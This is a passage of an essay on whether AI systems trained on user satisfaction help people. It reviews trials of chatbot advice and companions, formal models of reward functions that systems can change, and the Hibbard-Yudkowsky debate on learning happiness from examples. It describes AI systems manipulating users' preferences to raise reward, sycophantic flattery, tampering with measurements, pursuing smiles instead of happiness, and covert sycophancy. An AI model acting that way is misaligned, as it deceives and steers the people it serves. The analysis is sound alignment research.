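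Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute ran a randomised trial with a representative sample of 2,302 people (*People readily follow personal advice from AI*, 2025). Most of them talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked to it about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75 percent of those who had received personal advice said they had followed it. Even among those with very serious problems, the figure was 62 percent.

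Yet by then the people who had received advice were no better off than the control group, on a combined score from ten questionnaires about mood, health and wellbeing. Immediately after the conversation they had felt slightly worse, perhaps because they had spent it discussing their problems. There was no sign of lasting harm either. Between 6 and 8 percent of people developed markedly worse symptoms of depression or anxiety, regardless of which conversation they had. People who followed the advice improved more than people who ignored it, but the same was true of advice about hobbies, so the difference may reflect how motivated they were.

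This trial tested advice from a model that was not trained on the participants' satisfaction. It used the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, which predates the flattering update by almost a year, and participants had only a single conversation with it. The trial cannot show whether such a conversation is better than none, because the control group also talked to the chatbot, and about 60 percent of that group also said they had followed its advice. But a company that counted how many users acted on its chatbot's suggestions would have recorded a success, and the trial does show that following advice is a poor proxy for benefiting from it.

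Some of the results favour chatbots. When the model had personal information about participants, 78 percent followed its advice, compared with 74 percent when it did not. Their wellbeing at follow-up was also slightly better, though still no better than the control group's. Only 0.09 percent of the model's messages contained potentially harmful advice, and the researchers' filter blocked all of them. Luettgau and colleagues stress that they studied the general population, and that one short conversation provides little evidence about vulnerable people who talk to a chatbot for months.

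### Chatbots as companions

Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) describes a study in *Nature Human Behaviour* of people who use chatbots more intensively. The researchers surveyed 1,131 users of Character.AI, a service where people create artificial characters and talk to them. Just under 12 percent said companionship was their main reason for using it, but about half described a chatbot as a friend, companion or romantic partner. Of the conversations that 244 of them donated, more than 80 percent centred on emotional and social support. A company that relied on users' stated reasons would have underestimated how many were looking for comfort.

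Heavier chatbot use at first appeared to go with higher wellbeing, and it did for people who were proud of their use or found it meaningful. Among people with few friends and relatives to confide in, heavy use went with lower wellbeing, most strongly if they had come for companionship. People more willing to share sensitive matters with a chatbot also tended to have lower wellbeing. An overall average would hide the unhappy group, much as the 2 percent were hidden among the contented users in Williams and colleagues' experiment.

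These correlations do not establish that companion chatbots make lonely people lonelier, since people may turn to them because they are already lonely or distressed. HIIT's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* describes research led by Aalto University that covered two years and found comfort in the short term, but a risk that users would later withdraw from the people who matter to them. The longer period strengthens the evidence, but people who seek out an artificial companion may already have been withdrawing from others.

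### An app designed to improve wellbeing

The most encouraging evidence comes from Flourish, a mobile app designed around research on wellbeing. Users record how they feel and have a short conversation with a chatbot called Sunnie, which suggests an activity such as writing in a journal, walking in nature or complimenting someone. Many of the activities involve contact with other people. The app also awards badges and gives users a weekly report on their moods.

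Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, tested the app over six weeks in autumn 2024 on 486 students at three American campuses. They randomly assigned students to use the app at least twice a week or to join a waiting list, which served as the control group. By the sixth week, the app group reported more positive feelings than the control group, by about a third of a standard deviation, which researchers usually regard as a small to moderate difference. Their loneliness also fell faster, and their resilience and sense of belonging improved. Mindfulness and flourishing declined in the control group during the term but held steady in the app group. The study found no significant effect on negative feelings, depression, anxiety or stress. The students were not a clinical group, and most used the app for only 5 to 20 minutes a week.

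The trial's strengths are that the researchers registered their plan in advance, included students who hardly used the app in the analysis, and left recruitment and data collection to colleagues with no stake in the company that makes Flourish. But two of the researchers work for that company, and a third advises it and owns shares. Most of the reported effects were barely statistically significant, so few would remain significant after a strict correction for the number of outcomes measured. The control group also received nothing, so some of the gain could come from the attention or from expecting to feel better. In the British trial, the control group also had a chatbot to talk to, and the advantage of personal advice disappeared. Six weeks of suggested activities could still plausibly help people more than one conversation does.

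Even if all the gains are real, they do not show that a system trained to maximise wellbeing ratings would help people. The designers of Flourish based its activities on existing research, and Cachia and colleagues used the students' survey answers to judge the app, not to train it. In the GPT-4o update, ratings were part of the training target, so training favoured whatever answers raised them, including some no designer would have chosen. If the makers of Flourish began training Sunnie on the moods users record, it might learn to suggest better activities. It might also learn to agree with students because they then report better moods, and researchers would struggle to tell which had happened from a later trial that asked similar questions.

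## Which preferences count when a system can change them

In Cheng and colleagues' experiment, people who discussed a quarrel with an affirming chatbot were less willing to apologise afterwards. One of them might have started the conversation intending to apologise and ended it intending not to. A designer who wants the chatbot to respect that person's preferences must choose between the one they started with and the one the chatbot led them to.

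Friends and newspapers also change what people want, but AI systems can do it quickly. According to *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), a conversation of at most ten minutes with a language model moved people's reported priorities towards personal concerns by 0.31 to 0.43 points on the rating scale, compared with people who saw AI material but had no conversation. The shift was temporary, and the extra time for reflection may have caused part of it. Other changes last longer. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, cite research in which short AI-generated dialogues weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20 percent on average for at least two months. Few people would object to that, so a ban on all influence would also prevent some beneficial changes.

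### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Engineers usually model what a person wants as one fixed reward function. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the person a whole family of them. Each belongs to a "cognitive state", which covers anything that affects how the person evaluates events, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. At every step the system acts, and its action can change the world, the person's cognitive state or both. The score for a step is

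R_θ(s, a, s′),

where s is the situation, a is the system's action, s′ is the situation that follows, and θ is the cognitive state from which the person judges the step. The same step can therefore score well by one version of a person and badly by another. Often no policy is best by every version that the person could become, and Carroll and colleagues call such cases normatively ambiguous. The designer then has to choose which θ to use at each step, because the model does not supply an answer.

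Their main example is a man called Bob. An AI system can show him conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a believer, or do nothing, which lets him keep or regain his original views. Bob as he is now never wants to see this material, even if he were to become a believer. As a believer, he would always want to see it. By his original preferences, the first exposure scores −100. By his altered preferences, each later exposure scores +100. Count doing nothing as 0. Exposing Bob at every one of H steps then gives a total of

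−100 + 100 × (H − 1),

which is −100 over one step, 0 over two and +100 over three. A system that maximises satisfaction as it occurs therefore gains nothing by altering Bob over one or two steps, but it will alter him once its horizon, the number of steps it plans for, exceeds two. Giving inaction a small value, such as 10 a step, would not change this. The objective does not mention changing Bob. Changing him simply raises the total, so a search for the highest total leads there.

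Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for a person who has two possible cognitive states and cannot return to the original one after a change. A system that plans far enough ahead will make the change if its long-run average score could be higher afterwards than it could ever be without the change. It will do so however strongly the person objects beforehand, because the objection counts for only a limited number of steps, while the gains keep accumulating.

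A hedonist who defends altering people for their own happiness might accept this and say that Bob ends up better off. But the sum supports this only if a point from the original Bob is worth as much as a point from the believer, and it is hard to see how anyone could establish that. If the original Bob knew that the system would add up the scores, he would have reason to rate the exposure at −1,000 to prevent it. The believer would then have reason to answer with +1,000, and so on.

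Maximising current satisfaction can even go against a preference that never changes. In another example, a person scores being left alone at 5 and being influenced at 0. Once the system has influenced him, he scores them at 25 and 20, so he still prefers being left alone by 5 points. Yet the system influences him at every step except the last, because it gets 20 a step from influencing the altered person and only 5 from leaving the original person alone. The altered person is arguably happier, but the system has not respected his preferences.

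### Eight candidate objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, which differ in whose judgement counts. Besides Bob, they consider Derek, adapted from a case of Parfit's. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if poetry would not make him happy, but he has done nothing about it. His AI assistant could push him to become one. Once he lives as a poet, he dislikes the life and scores each further step at −10. The table shows what a system would do under each objective if Bob starts with his original views and Derek with his ambition.

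| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Bob | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | The person at each moment | Alters him | Leaves him alone |
| Final | The person at the end | Alters him | Pushes him into poetry |
| Initial | The person at the start | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry |
| Natural | The person as he would have become without the system | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry |
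| Constrained | The person at each moment, but the system may not influence him | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |
| Short-sighted | The person now, looking one step ahead | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry |
| Privileged | A version that the designers choose | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice |
| Better by every version | Every version he could become | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |

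Optimising for current preferences protects Derek, because his dislike of the poet's life counts against the plan, but it turns Bob into a believer. Recommender systems trained to maximise clicks over time come close to this objective, since each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. A chatbot trained to maximise thumbs-up ratings over a whole conversation would also come close.

Using final preferences appeals to anyone who trusts hindsight, but it lets the system shape the person who will do the judging. The system alters Bob even if it plans only one step ahead, because his original objection no longer counts at all. RLHF is similar in one respect, because people judge an answer only after reading it, when flattery or missing information may already have changed their judgement.

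A system that counts only people's initial preferences can still have reason to change them, as Derek's case shows. Initial preferences look safer because a system that ignores all later changes seems to have no reason to cause any. But Derek's original preferences favour writing poetry, so the system pushes him into it and keeps him there, however unhappy he becomes. The numbers in the example could be changed to make him arbitrarily unhappy.

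Serving initial preferences can also lock people in. If Bob already believed in conspiracy theories when the system learned what he wanted, it would keep showing them to him and steer him back to them if he began to doubt. Carroll and colleagues also imagine Charlie, who endorses unhealthy patterns of thought when he first uses a therapy chatbot. A chatbot that optimises for those views may encourage them even if he would otherwise have come to question them. Asking people again from time to time what they want may not help, because someone the system has kept in one state may well ask to stay in it.

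Tomašev and colleagues study this danger in a simulated population. Each assistant keeps a running average of its user's values,

new M = (1 − λ) × M + λ × V,

where V stands for the user's values, M for the assistant's estimate of them and λ for the speed at which the assistant learns. Its influence pulls the user towards M. When λ is low, the estimate is out of date, and a strong pull makes it harder for people to adapt as society changes. They may keep relying on the assistant anyway, because in the model people trust an assistant that agrees with them, even when both are out of step with the world around them. These are equations and simulated people, so the study cannot show how strong the pull is in real life.

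A system that follows natural preferences, the ones a person would have had without it, leaves some room for growth. It protects Bob, who would have kept his views. But it pushes Derek into poetry as well, because he would have kept his ambition. It also gives no weight to the judgement of someone who has changed for the better with its help.

The constrained objective forbids the system from changing how a person's preferences develop, but lets it serve their current preferences within that limit. This protects both Bob and Derek, but in most of Carroll and colleagues' examples it also stops the system from doing anything. It would forbid a tutor from making a pupil enjoy mathematics, or a therapy chatbot from changing how its users saw their lives.

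A short-sighted system never accepts Bob's −100 for the sake of later gains. But it can still learn to influence users in ways that raise its reward immediately, such as clickbait, which gets a click but makes users distrust the site later. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait, but a longer horizon might also let a system discover how to make viewers addicted. It can be hard to tell how far ahead a system plans. A site might choose each video by predicting how much the user will watch in the rest of the session, then retrain on the results. If it repeats this often enough, it can end up with much the same policy as if it had planned the whole session.

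With a privileged objective, the designers choose one version of the person as the right judge, perhaps a calm and well-informed one. Carroll and colleagues see nothing wrong with this if the designers choose well, but choosing well is as hard as deciding what an idealised Ruth would be like. If the designers trust Derek's ambition, for example, the system pushes him into poetry.

Carroll and colleagues propose the remaining objective themselves. Every version of the person that could come about must judge the system's policy to be at least as good as inaction. If several policies pass, the system must choose one that cannot be made better for one version without becoming worse for another. The system can therefore help when the versions agree. In one example, Taylor is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. The undecided Taylor, the cook and the teacher all think staying stuck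 would be worst, so the system may encourage either career. When the versions disagree, any of them can veto a policy, including a version that only manipulation could produce. For Bob and Derek, this means the system can only do nothing.

These examples are deliberately simple and assume that the designer knows exactly how a person's preferences would change. They show that each objective can fail, but not how often. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew suggests a compromise in which we weight the values of a person's past, present and future selves and choose the option that does best overall. Carroll and colleagues regard this as progress. But somebody has to set the weights, and a person who reconsiders them at every decision may end up with inconsistent plans.

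A better formula may not settle the matter, because people can want different outcomes in cases with identical scores. Diana is tired and scrolling through bad news on the couch. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise, but she does not want it to. Once she has some energy, she is glad of the nudges and wants more, even for times when she will be tired again. Carroll and colleagues give her case the same mathematical structure as Bob's, with −100 for the first nudge and +100 for each later one. Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana and the other system to leave Bob alone, but a rule based only on the scores has to treat the two cases alike.

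The two cases must therefore differ in something the scores leave out. Perhaps Diana signed up for the trainer and told it to ignore her groans, while nobody asked Bob. The model has no direct way to record this, because a person in it can score what the system does but cannot state a preference about being changed. Carroll and colleagues suggest adding such preferences to capture autonomy better.

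### Limits on how far and how fast

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, think that giving every version of a person a veto would often lead to inaction. They regard influence on preferences as natural and unavoidable. They worry mainly about large or rapid shifts that a system causes, so they propose capping those shifts.

Their caps depend on a baseline policy, which represents how the person's preferences would have developed under some reference course of events. Let d(t) be the distance at time t between the preferences expected under the system's policy and those expected under the baseline. Kanwal and Tran require that

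d(0) + d(1) + … + d(T) ≤ B, and d(t) ≤ δ at every time t,

where B is a budget for total influence and δ is a limit meant to control its speed.

Suppose that under the baseline Ruth's wish to ring her sister would stay at 8 out of 10. The teatime sedative lowers it to 1 in a single evening, a distance of 7, so a limit of 1 forbids it. Gentle distraction lowers her wish by only a tenth of a point each week. After 20 weeks it has fallen to 6, and the weekly distances, from 0.1 up to 2.0, add up to 21. A budget of 10 would forbid this too. The caps rule out slow changes as well as sudden ones, even when Ruth is content with the result.

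However, the formula does not quite do what Kanwal and Tran want. Because d(t) measures Ruth's distance from the baseline rather than her movement since the week before, the limit of 1 would stop the distraction in week 11, even though the distraction never moves her by more than a tenth of a point a week. A true speed limit would have to apply to the change in d(t) from one week to the next. The budget also penalises lasting help, since a permanent improvement uses up more of it every week. And because the distance compares expected preferences, opposite changes can cancel out, so a system equally likely to push somebody to the political left or right might show no influence at all. Kanwal and Tran present their mathematics as a sketch, and these problems could probably all be fixed.

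Choosing the baseline is harder, and Kanwal and Tran leave it open, suggesting minimal intervention in some settings and a human tutor in education. They accept that a baseline of no intervention is useful against manipulation but fails when someone's existing course is harmful, as with addiction or violence. For example, a compulsive gambler would keep gambling without intervention, so a system that helped him to stop would soon exceed its budget, while one that kept him gambling would use none of it.

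The choice of baseline largely determines which changes count as influence, but it can be unclear what "no intervention" means. A website has to show its visitors something. In their clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues count ordinary news as doing nothing because a site ranked by users' votes would show it by default, and they admit that this is somewhat arbitrary. For Ruth, the baseline might be the home as it was before the system arrived, but the carers cheered and distracted people then too. Nobody can observe how she would have developed without the system, so the owners would have to estimate it.

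Kanwal and Tran add other constraints. For instance, the system should not worsen people's factual errors, and people should not regret the outcome at the end. None of the constraints requires the system to ask people beforehand, but the caps make approval at the end more trustworthy, because someone who has changed only a little still judges by nearly the same standards as before.

### A patient who asked to be happier

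Doctors who can alter moods directly already face some of these questions. In deep brain stimulation, surgeons implant electrodes that deliver a weak current to a chosen part of the brain, and a remote control adjusts the settings. *How happy is too happy?* (Synofzik, Schlaepfer and Fins, 2012) discusses a patient who wanted more of the good mood the current gave him. Nautilus' *Can You Overdose on Happiness?*, an extract from a book by the science writer Lone Frank, gives the details.

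The patient was a 33-year-old German man with severe obsessive-compulsive disorder and anxiety. A few years earlier, doctors had implanted electrodes in his nucleus accumbens, a central part of the brain's reward system, and his symptoms had improved. When he came to a hospital in Tübingen for a new battery, the neurologist Matthis Synofzik tried settings from 1 to 5 volts and asked him to rate his wellbeing and his anxiety from 1 to 10.

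At 1 volt the man rated his wellbeing at about 2 and his anxiety at 8. At 2 volts the ratings were 3 and 6. At 4 volts his wellbeing reached 10, his anxiety vanished, and he compared the feeling to being high on drugs. At 5 volts he called it "fantastic but a bit too much", and his anxiety rose to 7. The two men agreed on 3 volts, which left his wellbeing and anxiety at roughly normal levels, whereas a system that maximised his wellbeing rating would have chosen 4 volts.

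The next day, before going home, the man asked Synofzik to turn the voltage up after all. He felt fine, but he wanted to be a "little happier" in the coming weeks. Synofzik refused, saying that permanent rapture might not be healthy and that people should leave room for natural changes of mood. The man gave in and agreed to come back for check-ups, but he soon stopped attending, and his doctors lost track of him.

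Unlike Ruth's sedation, his request came from someone who had tried the higher settings and knew what he was asking for. He also made it at 3 volts, in an ordinary mood, so it is better evidence of what he wanted than the same request at 4 volts would have been. But even at 3 volts his brain was being stimulated, and he had felt the euphoria of the maximum setting only the day before, so he may not have been the best judge of how much of it he needed.

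Synofzik and his colleagues wrote that doctors need not exceed established therapeutic levels just because a patient wants them to, since patients "don't decide how to calibrate a heart pacemaker". Frank objects that few people understand heart rhythms but everyone is an expert on their own mood. Her point is a good one about feelings but weaker about consequences, because a patient can know exactly how 4 volts feels and have no idea what a month of it would do to his work or judgement.

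Synofzik and colleagues did not think it inherently wrong to raise someone's happiness in this way. They pointed to the lack of evidence that it benefits people and to the cost. Nautilus puts this at $20,000 for the device and $50,000 to $100,000 for the operation and hospital care. That is a reason not to implant electrodes in healthy people, but this man already had them, so the main added cost of a higher voltage would have been draining a $5,000 battery sooner.

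The doctors also used normal mood as their baseline. The American neurologist Helen Mayberg, who pioneered brain stimulation for depression, told Frank that she brings patients "from minus 10 to 0", and that what happens from there is their own responsibility. This is a sensible division of labour for a doctor with scarce time and a risky treatment, but it does not show that a mood above normal is bad for anyone.

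The case shows that a patient's consent allows a doctor to act but does not oblige him to. Giving the man 4 volts at his own request would not have altered him against his will, but Synofzik was still free to decline. The man's doctors did not know whether a higher setting was reasonably safe. The designers of an AI system that could make people happier would likewise need to know that the change was reasonably safe, even if those people had agreed to it.

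Frank also describes a woman who could adjust the current herself. According to a 1986 journal article, surgeons had implanted an electrode in her brain to relieve unbearable chronic pain and had given her a device to control it. She found the stimulation erotic and began to use it for whole days at close to full power. She neglected her husband, her children and her hygiene, suffered episodes of irregular heartbeat, and developed an open sore on the finger she used to adjust the current. After about two years, her family pressed her to seek help. She had presumably agreed to pain relief, and she chose every later increase herself, but she never agreed in advance to the life that resulted.

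### Asking before and asking after

Bob, like Ruth, could answer freely only before the system had changed him. The believer's enthusiasm for conspiracy theories is circular evidence, because it was produced by the influence it is supposed to justify. Asking in advance also rules out secret methods, because the home or the company has to say what it intends to do. It also helps to distinguish Diana's case from Bob's. If she asked her trainer to push her on tired evenings, the trainer is following her own plan when it does so.

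Some scholars nevertheless rely on later approval. Carroll and colleagues describe a debate about nudges, which are small changes in how officials or companies present a choice to steer people. The philosopher L. A. Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein hold that a nudge is legitimate if it leaves people better off as they themselves judge afterwards. Pettigrew objects that a nudge might pass this test by manipulating people's preferences. He proposes as a rule of thumb that people should consider the nudge beneficial both before and after it happens. Carroll and colleagues extend his idea to long sequences of actions with their requirement that every version of a person approve.

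Pettigrew's objection applies most clearly to influence that is methodical and secret. Nobody sought Ruth's agreement, and her approval after months of distraction cannot replace it, for much the same reason that the approval fails Sumner's test of authenticity. Later answers are still useful, but a complaint is more informative than approval. A system that has made people easier to please will tend to produce approval whether or not the change was good for them, so if they object anyway, something has probably gone wrong. The home should therefore take any complaint Ruth makes after a change very seriously.

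Agreement in advance is not enough by itself, as Derek's case shows. Asked beforehand, he would probably welcome a push into poetry, and he would be miserable as a result. Paul argues that some experiences transform people so deeply that they cannot know in advance what their new life will be like. Brain stimulation may be one of these experiences. *Losing Meaning*, an article on how such treatments affect people's sense of who they are, reports that some patients felt alienated, became more impulsive or said they were "feeling like a robot", although how often the stimulation causes this is disputed. A patient can learn about these risks beforehand and still not know how he will feel about the effects if they occur.

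So people need a way to stop a change that they have agreed to, and this works best when the change is reversible. When Mayberg's team first stimulated a depressed patient's brain in 2003, the woman felt a sudden calm, which vanished as soon as the team switched the current off. A doctor can therefore try a setting for an agreed period, return to the old one and ask the patient again. The patient can give an opinion under each setting, knowing what the other felt like. Nobody can temporarily remove Bob's beliefs to find out whether he wants them back, which is a reason to demand more before changing someone's beliefs than before adjusting brain stimulation.

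A right to stop creates a difficulty because people sometimes ask for help resisting their own later wishes. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that request and order fast food. If the assistant always follows her latest instruction, her first request was pointless, but if it always follows the earliest, she can never change her mind. A delay would help. The assistant could refuse tonight's order but let her cancel the rule from tomorrow morning, which would give a craving time to pass and still let her change her mind.

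This arrangement suits Alice because she set the rule herself and it covers only her meals. It would be much less acceptable for an assistant to infer from her health records that she would want such a rule and then hold her to it, or to soothe her worries about her health until she is happy to eat badly. In Carroll and colleagues' version of the story, an assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction learns to soothe her in this way, and she ends up truly satisfied.

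A small child cannot consent in advance to an education that will shape her tastes, and the man with dementia cannot weigh up a new drug. Other people have to decide for them, and later approval may be the best check available. Most adults who look back on learning to read are glad of it, and they explain why using abilities that reading gave them. This resembles the circularity in Bob's case, but reading makes it easier to find out what is wrong with one's schooling, whereas the sedative makes it harder for Ruth to notice anything wrong with the home.

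Chatbot makers often do not know in advance how a system will change its users. OpenAI did not plan for GPT-4o to fuel users' anger, so it could not have asked them to agree to that beforehand. Users would learn almost nothing from a general warning in the terms of service that the product may affect what they want. A company can only watch for unforeseen changes, tell users what it has found and let them decide whether to keep using the product.

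## Whether a machine can learn what happiness means from examples

A company that watches for changes in its users needs a way to recognise whether they are happy, and nobody has written a rule for this. Engineers usually handle this sort of problem by having people label examples and training a system to learn the rule from them. Bill Hibbard proposed doing this for happiness, and he and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued for years about whether it could work.

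### Hibbard's machines and the smiley faces

In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) proposed a two-stage plan, which Yudkowsky later quoted in his essay *Magical Categories*. Engineers would first build fairly simple machines that learned to recognise happiness and unhappiness in "human facial expressions, human voices and human body language". They would then build what these machines had learned into more intelligent machines as their values, so that human happiness rewarded the more intelligent machines and unhappiness punished them. Hibbard hoped this would give them "unconditional love for all humans".

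Yudkowsky objected on a mailing list in 2003 that a euphoric drug would meet such a system's goal just as well, and so would "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins". In a 2006 draft book chapter, he asked whether the galaxy would "end up tiled with tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces". Hibbard (2006) replied that a superintelligence would recognise human expressions more accurately than people do and "will certainly not be fooled". In *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), he accused Yudkowsky of contradicting himself by imagining an AI clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley from a human face.

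Hibbard was right that a superintelligence could tell real human smiles from pictures of smiley faces. Yudkowsky agrees, and points out that a computer can tell any two different images apart by comparing their pixels. But a system that can tell them apart may still classify both as smiles, and one that counts only real human smiles may still pursue the smiles rather than the happiness behind them. The exchange mixes three questions: whether the system can tell the cases apart, whether its training determines how to classify new ones, and whether it pursues what its makers intended. Hibbard's reply about accuracy addresses only the first.

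### Why the labels run out

Suppose a system is trained on smiles labelled as positive and on frowns, cats, boats and cars labelled as negative, and it later encounters a molecular smiley face. The rules "smiling human faces" and "anything shaped like a smile" both fit every training example, so the labels provide no basis for choosing between them.

Yudkowsky shows how large this gap is by counting the possible rules for sorting images into smiles and non-smiles. A black-and-white image 256 pixels wide and 256 high has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images. A rule must classify every one of them, so there are 2^(2^65,536) possible rules. Each labelled image eliminates half of the remaining rules, but exactly half of those left still classify any given unlabelled image as a smile. The system's conclusions about new images therefore depend on its inductive bias, its built-in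 tendency to prefer some rules to others.

Learning from examples can still work. Image classifiers do well on ordinary new photographs because their inductive bias is good enough. But they can fail on cases unlike those in training, and testing may not reveal the problem. Yudkowsky retells a story, which he warns may be a legend, about a neural network that the US Army wanted to use to spot camouflaged tanks. The researchers trained it on 100 photos, half with tanks and half without, and it then classified another 100 photos perfectly. In the Pentagon's own tests it did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, and the network had learned to recognise the weather.

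Hibbard complained that he had never proposed using networks like the army's. That is a fair point about engineering, but the weather rule would fit those photos whatever method the researchers had used. To rule it out, they needed a photo of a tank in sunshine, and they had to think of the weather to know they needed one.

The cases missing from the examples are harder to think of for happiness, and people may not agree on the labels. Yudkowsky argues that we refuse to count the molecular smiley as a smile partly because we don't want a galaxy full of them. Somebody sorting paintings might say that the Mona Lisa is smiling, although she is only paint. As Armstrong also holds, where a concept's boundary should go depends on why we care about it, and a new technology can raise considerations that played no part in earlier labels. Yudkowsky's example is Terri Schiavo, an American woman with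 severe brain damage whose life support became the subject of a moral dispute. Pictures of living and dead people in ancient Greece could not have taught a machine whether switching off her life support was murder, because nobody there was on life support.

Hibbard had already changed his design by the 2006 exchange, and he asked Yudkowsky to criticise the new version. He had written in 2004 that a fixed recogniser was less safe in a changing world. In the new design, one set of processes would keep learning to recognise humans and their happiness, rewarded by agreement from the people it currently recognised. Another set would learn how to behave, rewarded by human happiness.

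This is a real improvement, because people could correct the machine in cases its first examples did not cover. Yudkowsky answered that the machine might then mass-produce things resembling programmers who say "Yes, that's happiness!" That scenario is far-fetched, but a system that learns from people's agreement does gain by making agreement easy to get, as OpenAI found with GPT-4o. Hibbard's machine would also consult only those it already recognised as human, so an early mistake about who counts as human could go uncorrected.

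### Smiling faces that say SAD

Armstrong and others at the company Aligned AI built HappyFaces, a small test of the problem of unsettled cases. Each image shows a face, smiling or not, with the word "HAPPY" or "SAD" written across it. In the labelled images, smiling faces always carry the word "HAPPY" and the other faces always carry "SAD", so a program can get every one right either by recognising smiles or by reading the words.

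The program then receives unlabelled images, some of which are mixed: a smiling face marked "SAD", or an unsmiling one marked "HAPPY". Whether a smiling face marked "SAD" belongs with the happy images depends on whether the designers wanted an emotion detector or a text reader. The program must therefore produce two classifiers, one for expressions and one for words, without any labels on the mixed images. A person can then settle which was intended by answering a question about a single mixed image. This uses the person's time efficiently, because the answer identifies the program's whole goal as well as the correct label for that image.

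The score is the average accuracy of the two classifiers on a set with equal numbers of all four combinations. A program that only learned to read would get all the words right and half the expressions, so it would score 0.75 without separating expressions from words. The test has two measures: the smallest share of mixed images at which both classifiers exceed 90 percent accuracy, and the average score as that share goes from 0 to 30 percent. Aligned AI's own method scored 0.925 when 10 percent of the unlabelled images were mixed, and averaged about 0.90 over the whole range.

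*ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) describes one such method, which trains two classifiers that must both get the labelled examples right. It finds the unlabelled examples on which the two disagree most and trains them to disagree more confidently on those. A slight initial difference between the classifiers can grow until each has learned a different concept, such as the type of bird in a photograph and the background behind it. On a standard set of bird photographs, where the background usually but not always matches the bird, ordinary training got 85 percent of the birds right overall and 51 percent in the hardest group. The new method got 93 percent right overall and 71 percent in the hardest group.

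They also tested the method on a problem much closer to the care home's, in which a model has to judge whether an outcome is really good or an agent has tampered with the measurements to make it look good. An example would be a system that stores an 8 after Ruth presses 4. On one of two datasets, the method was within a percentage point of the best specialised technique, although it used less information, and on the other it was further behind.

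The method has limits that matter for happiness. Somebody must guess beforehand how often the features disagree, and Daniels and colleagues found that a version set for frequent disagreement did badly when disagreement was rare. The two classifiers may also learn to disagree about something irrelevant. HappyFaces has only two features, which its designers chose, while happiness has many, and nobody has a complete list of them. If the features agreed in every unlabelled image, the program would have no data for telling them apart. This is a problem for molecular smileys, which do not exist yet. The first system to encounter smiles without people might be the one that had just made them, so a safe system would have to detect the ambiguity in its own plans before carrying them out. Aligned AI names this as an eventual aim.

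### Knowing what people mean and acting on it

Yudkowsky thinks Hibbard's machine would fail even if all this worked and it had a perfect concept of a human smile. While the machine was weak, it could produce smiles only by pleasing people, so it would seem to work. Once it was powerful enough, it could use surgery to fix people's faces in a permanent smile. These would still be human smiles, so the machine would not be mistaken about what a smile is.

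Hibbard (2003) answered this sort of objection by saying that he thought only an unintelligent machine would grab at immediate rewards. An intelligent one would predict the long-term effects of its behaviour, and its model of the world would equate human happiness with a loving family, enough food, freedom, friends and meaningful work. He compared it with a baby, who at first values touch, warmth and milk and grows up to love its mother. He also used himself as an example. He called the sound of happiness in his wife's voice "a simple, grounded value", yet said he had never thought of drugging her or replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

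An intelligent machine would learn that friends and freedom make people happy. It would also learn that drugs can produce the same happy faces and voices, possibly with less effort, and better prediction would only help it find the easiest method. Hibbard loves his wife, so he doesn't want the tape recording, which suggests that he never valued only the sound of her voice. The baby is a better argument, since it shows that simple rewards can grow into concern for another person. But intelligence alone doesn't guarantee that they will. People know that sexual desire evolved because it led to children, and they still use contraception.

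Langosco, Koch and colleagues, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, have since distinguished two ways a trained system can fail in unfamiliar conditions. It may lose its skills, as when a system trained on a video game can no longer play after the contrast of the images changes, or it may keep its skills and competently pursue the wrong goal. Hibbard's charge of contradiction assumes that a machine that fills the galaxy with smileys must have failed in the first way. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, add that a system can learn the wrong goal even when its designers specified the right one. If the care home rewarded only real happiness during training, and real happiness always came with a smile, the system might still learn to pursue smiles.

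### After machines learned to talk about happiness

Hibbard and Yudkowsky were arguing about machines that would start with almost no knowledge of human life. A language model learns from an enormous amount of human writing, including novels and psychology papers. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that such models absorb human values along with human knowledge, and that the "orthogonality thesis", which separates intelligence from values, therefore does not apply to them. In his view, their only goals come from users' prompts, and the remaining task is to make sure that they intelligently apply the values they have learned.

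Hibbard was partly right. A current chatbot can explain why a galaxy of smileys would contain no happiness and discuss whether forgotten pleasures count. Nobody has to teach it the concept of happiness from a few photographs. But the smiley case is now an easy test, because people have written about it for twenty years.

RLHF is also close to Hibbard's two stages, since developers first build a model of people's preferences and then train a chatbot against it. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) explains that people's recorded choices usually cover only a limited part of the possible prompts and answers, and do not directly constrain the preference model beyond that part. Training then favours answers that the preference model overrates, which amplifies its errors instead of averaging them out. A chatbot may therefore have a subtle understanding of happiness from its training text,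 while a much cruder measure shapes its behaviour.

Williams and colleagues' experiment showed that fluent talk about wellbeing is weak evidence of good aims. Two studies from 2026 looked at what models choose as well as what they can explain. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) tested 20 language models by making them choose between tasks and then perform the ones they had chosen. The models tended to avoid questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome, even if that answer would help. The study calls this covert sycophancy, and a company that checked only its chatbot's answers would miss it. More capable models had stronger and more coherent preferences overall.

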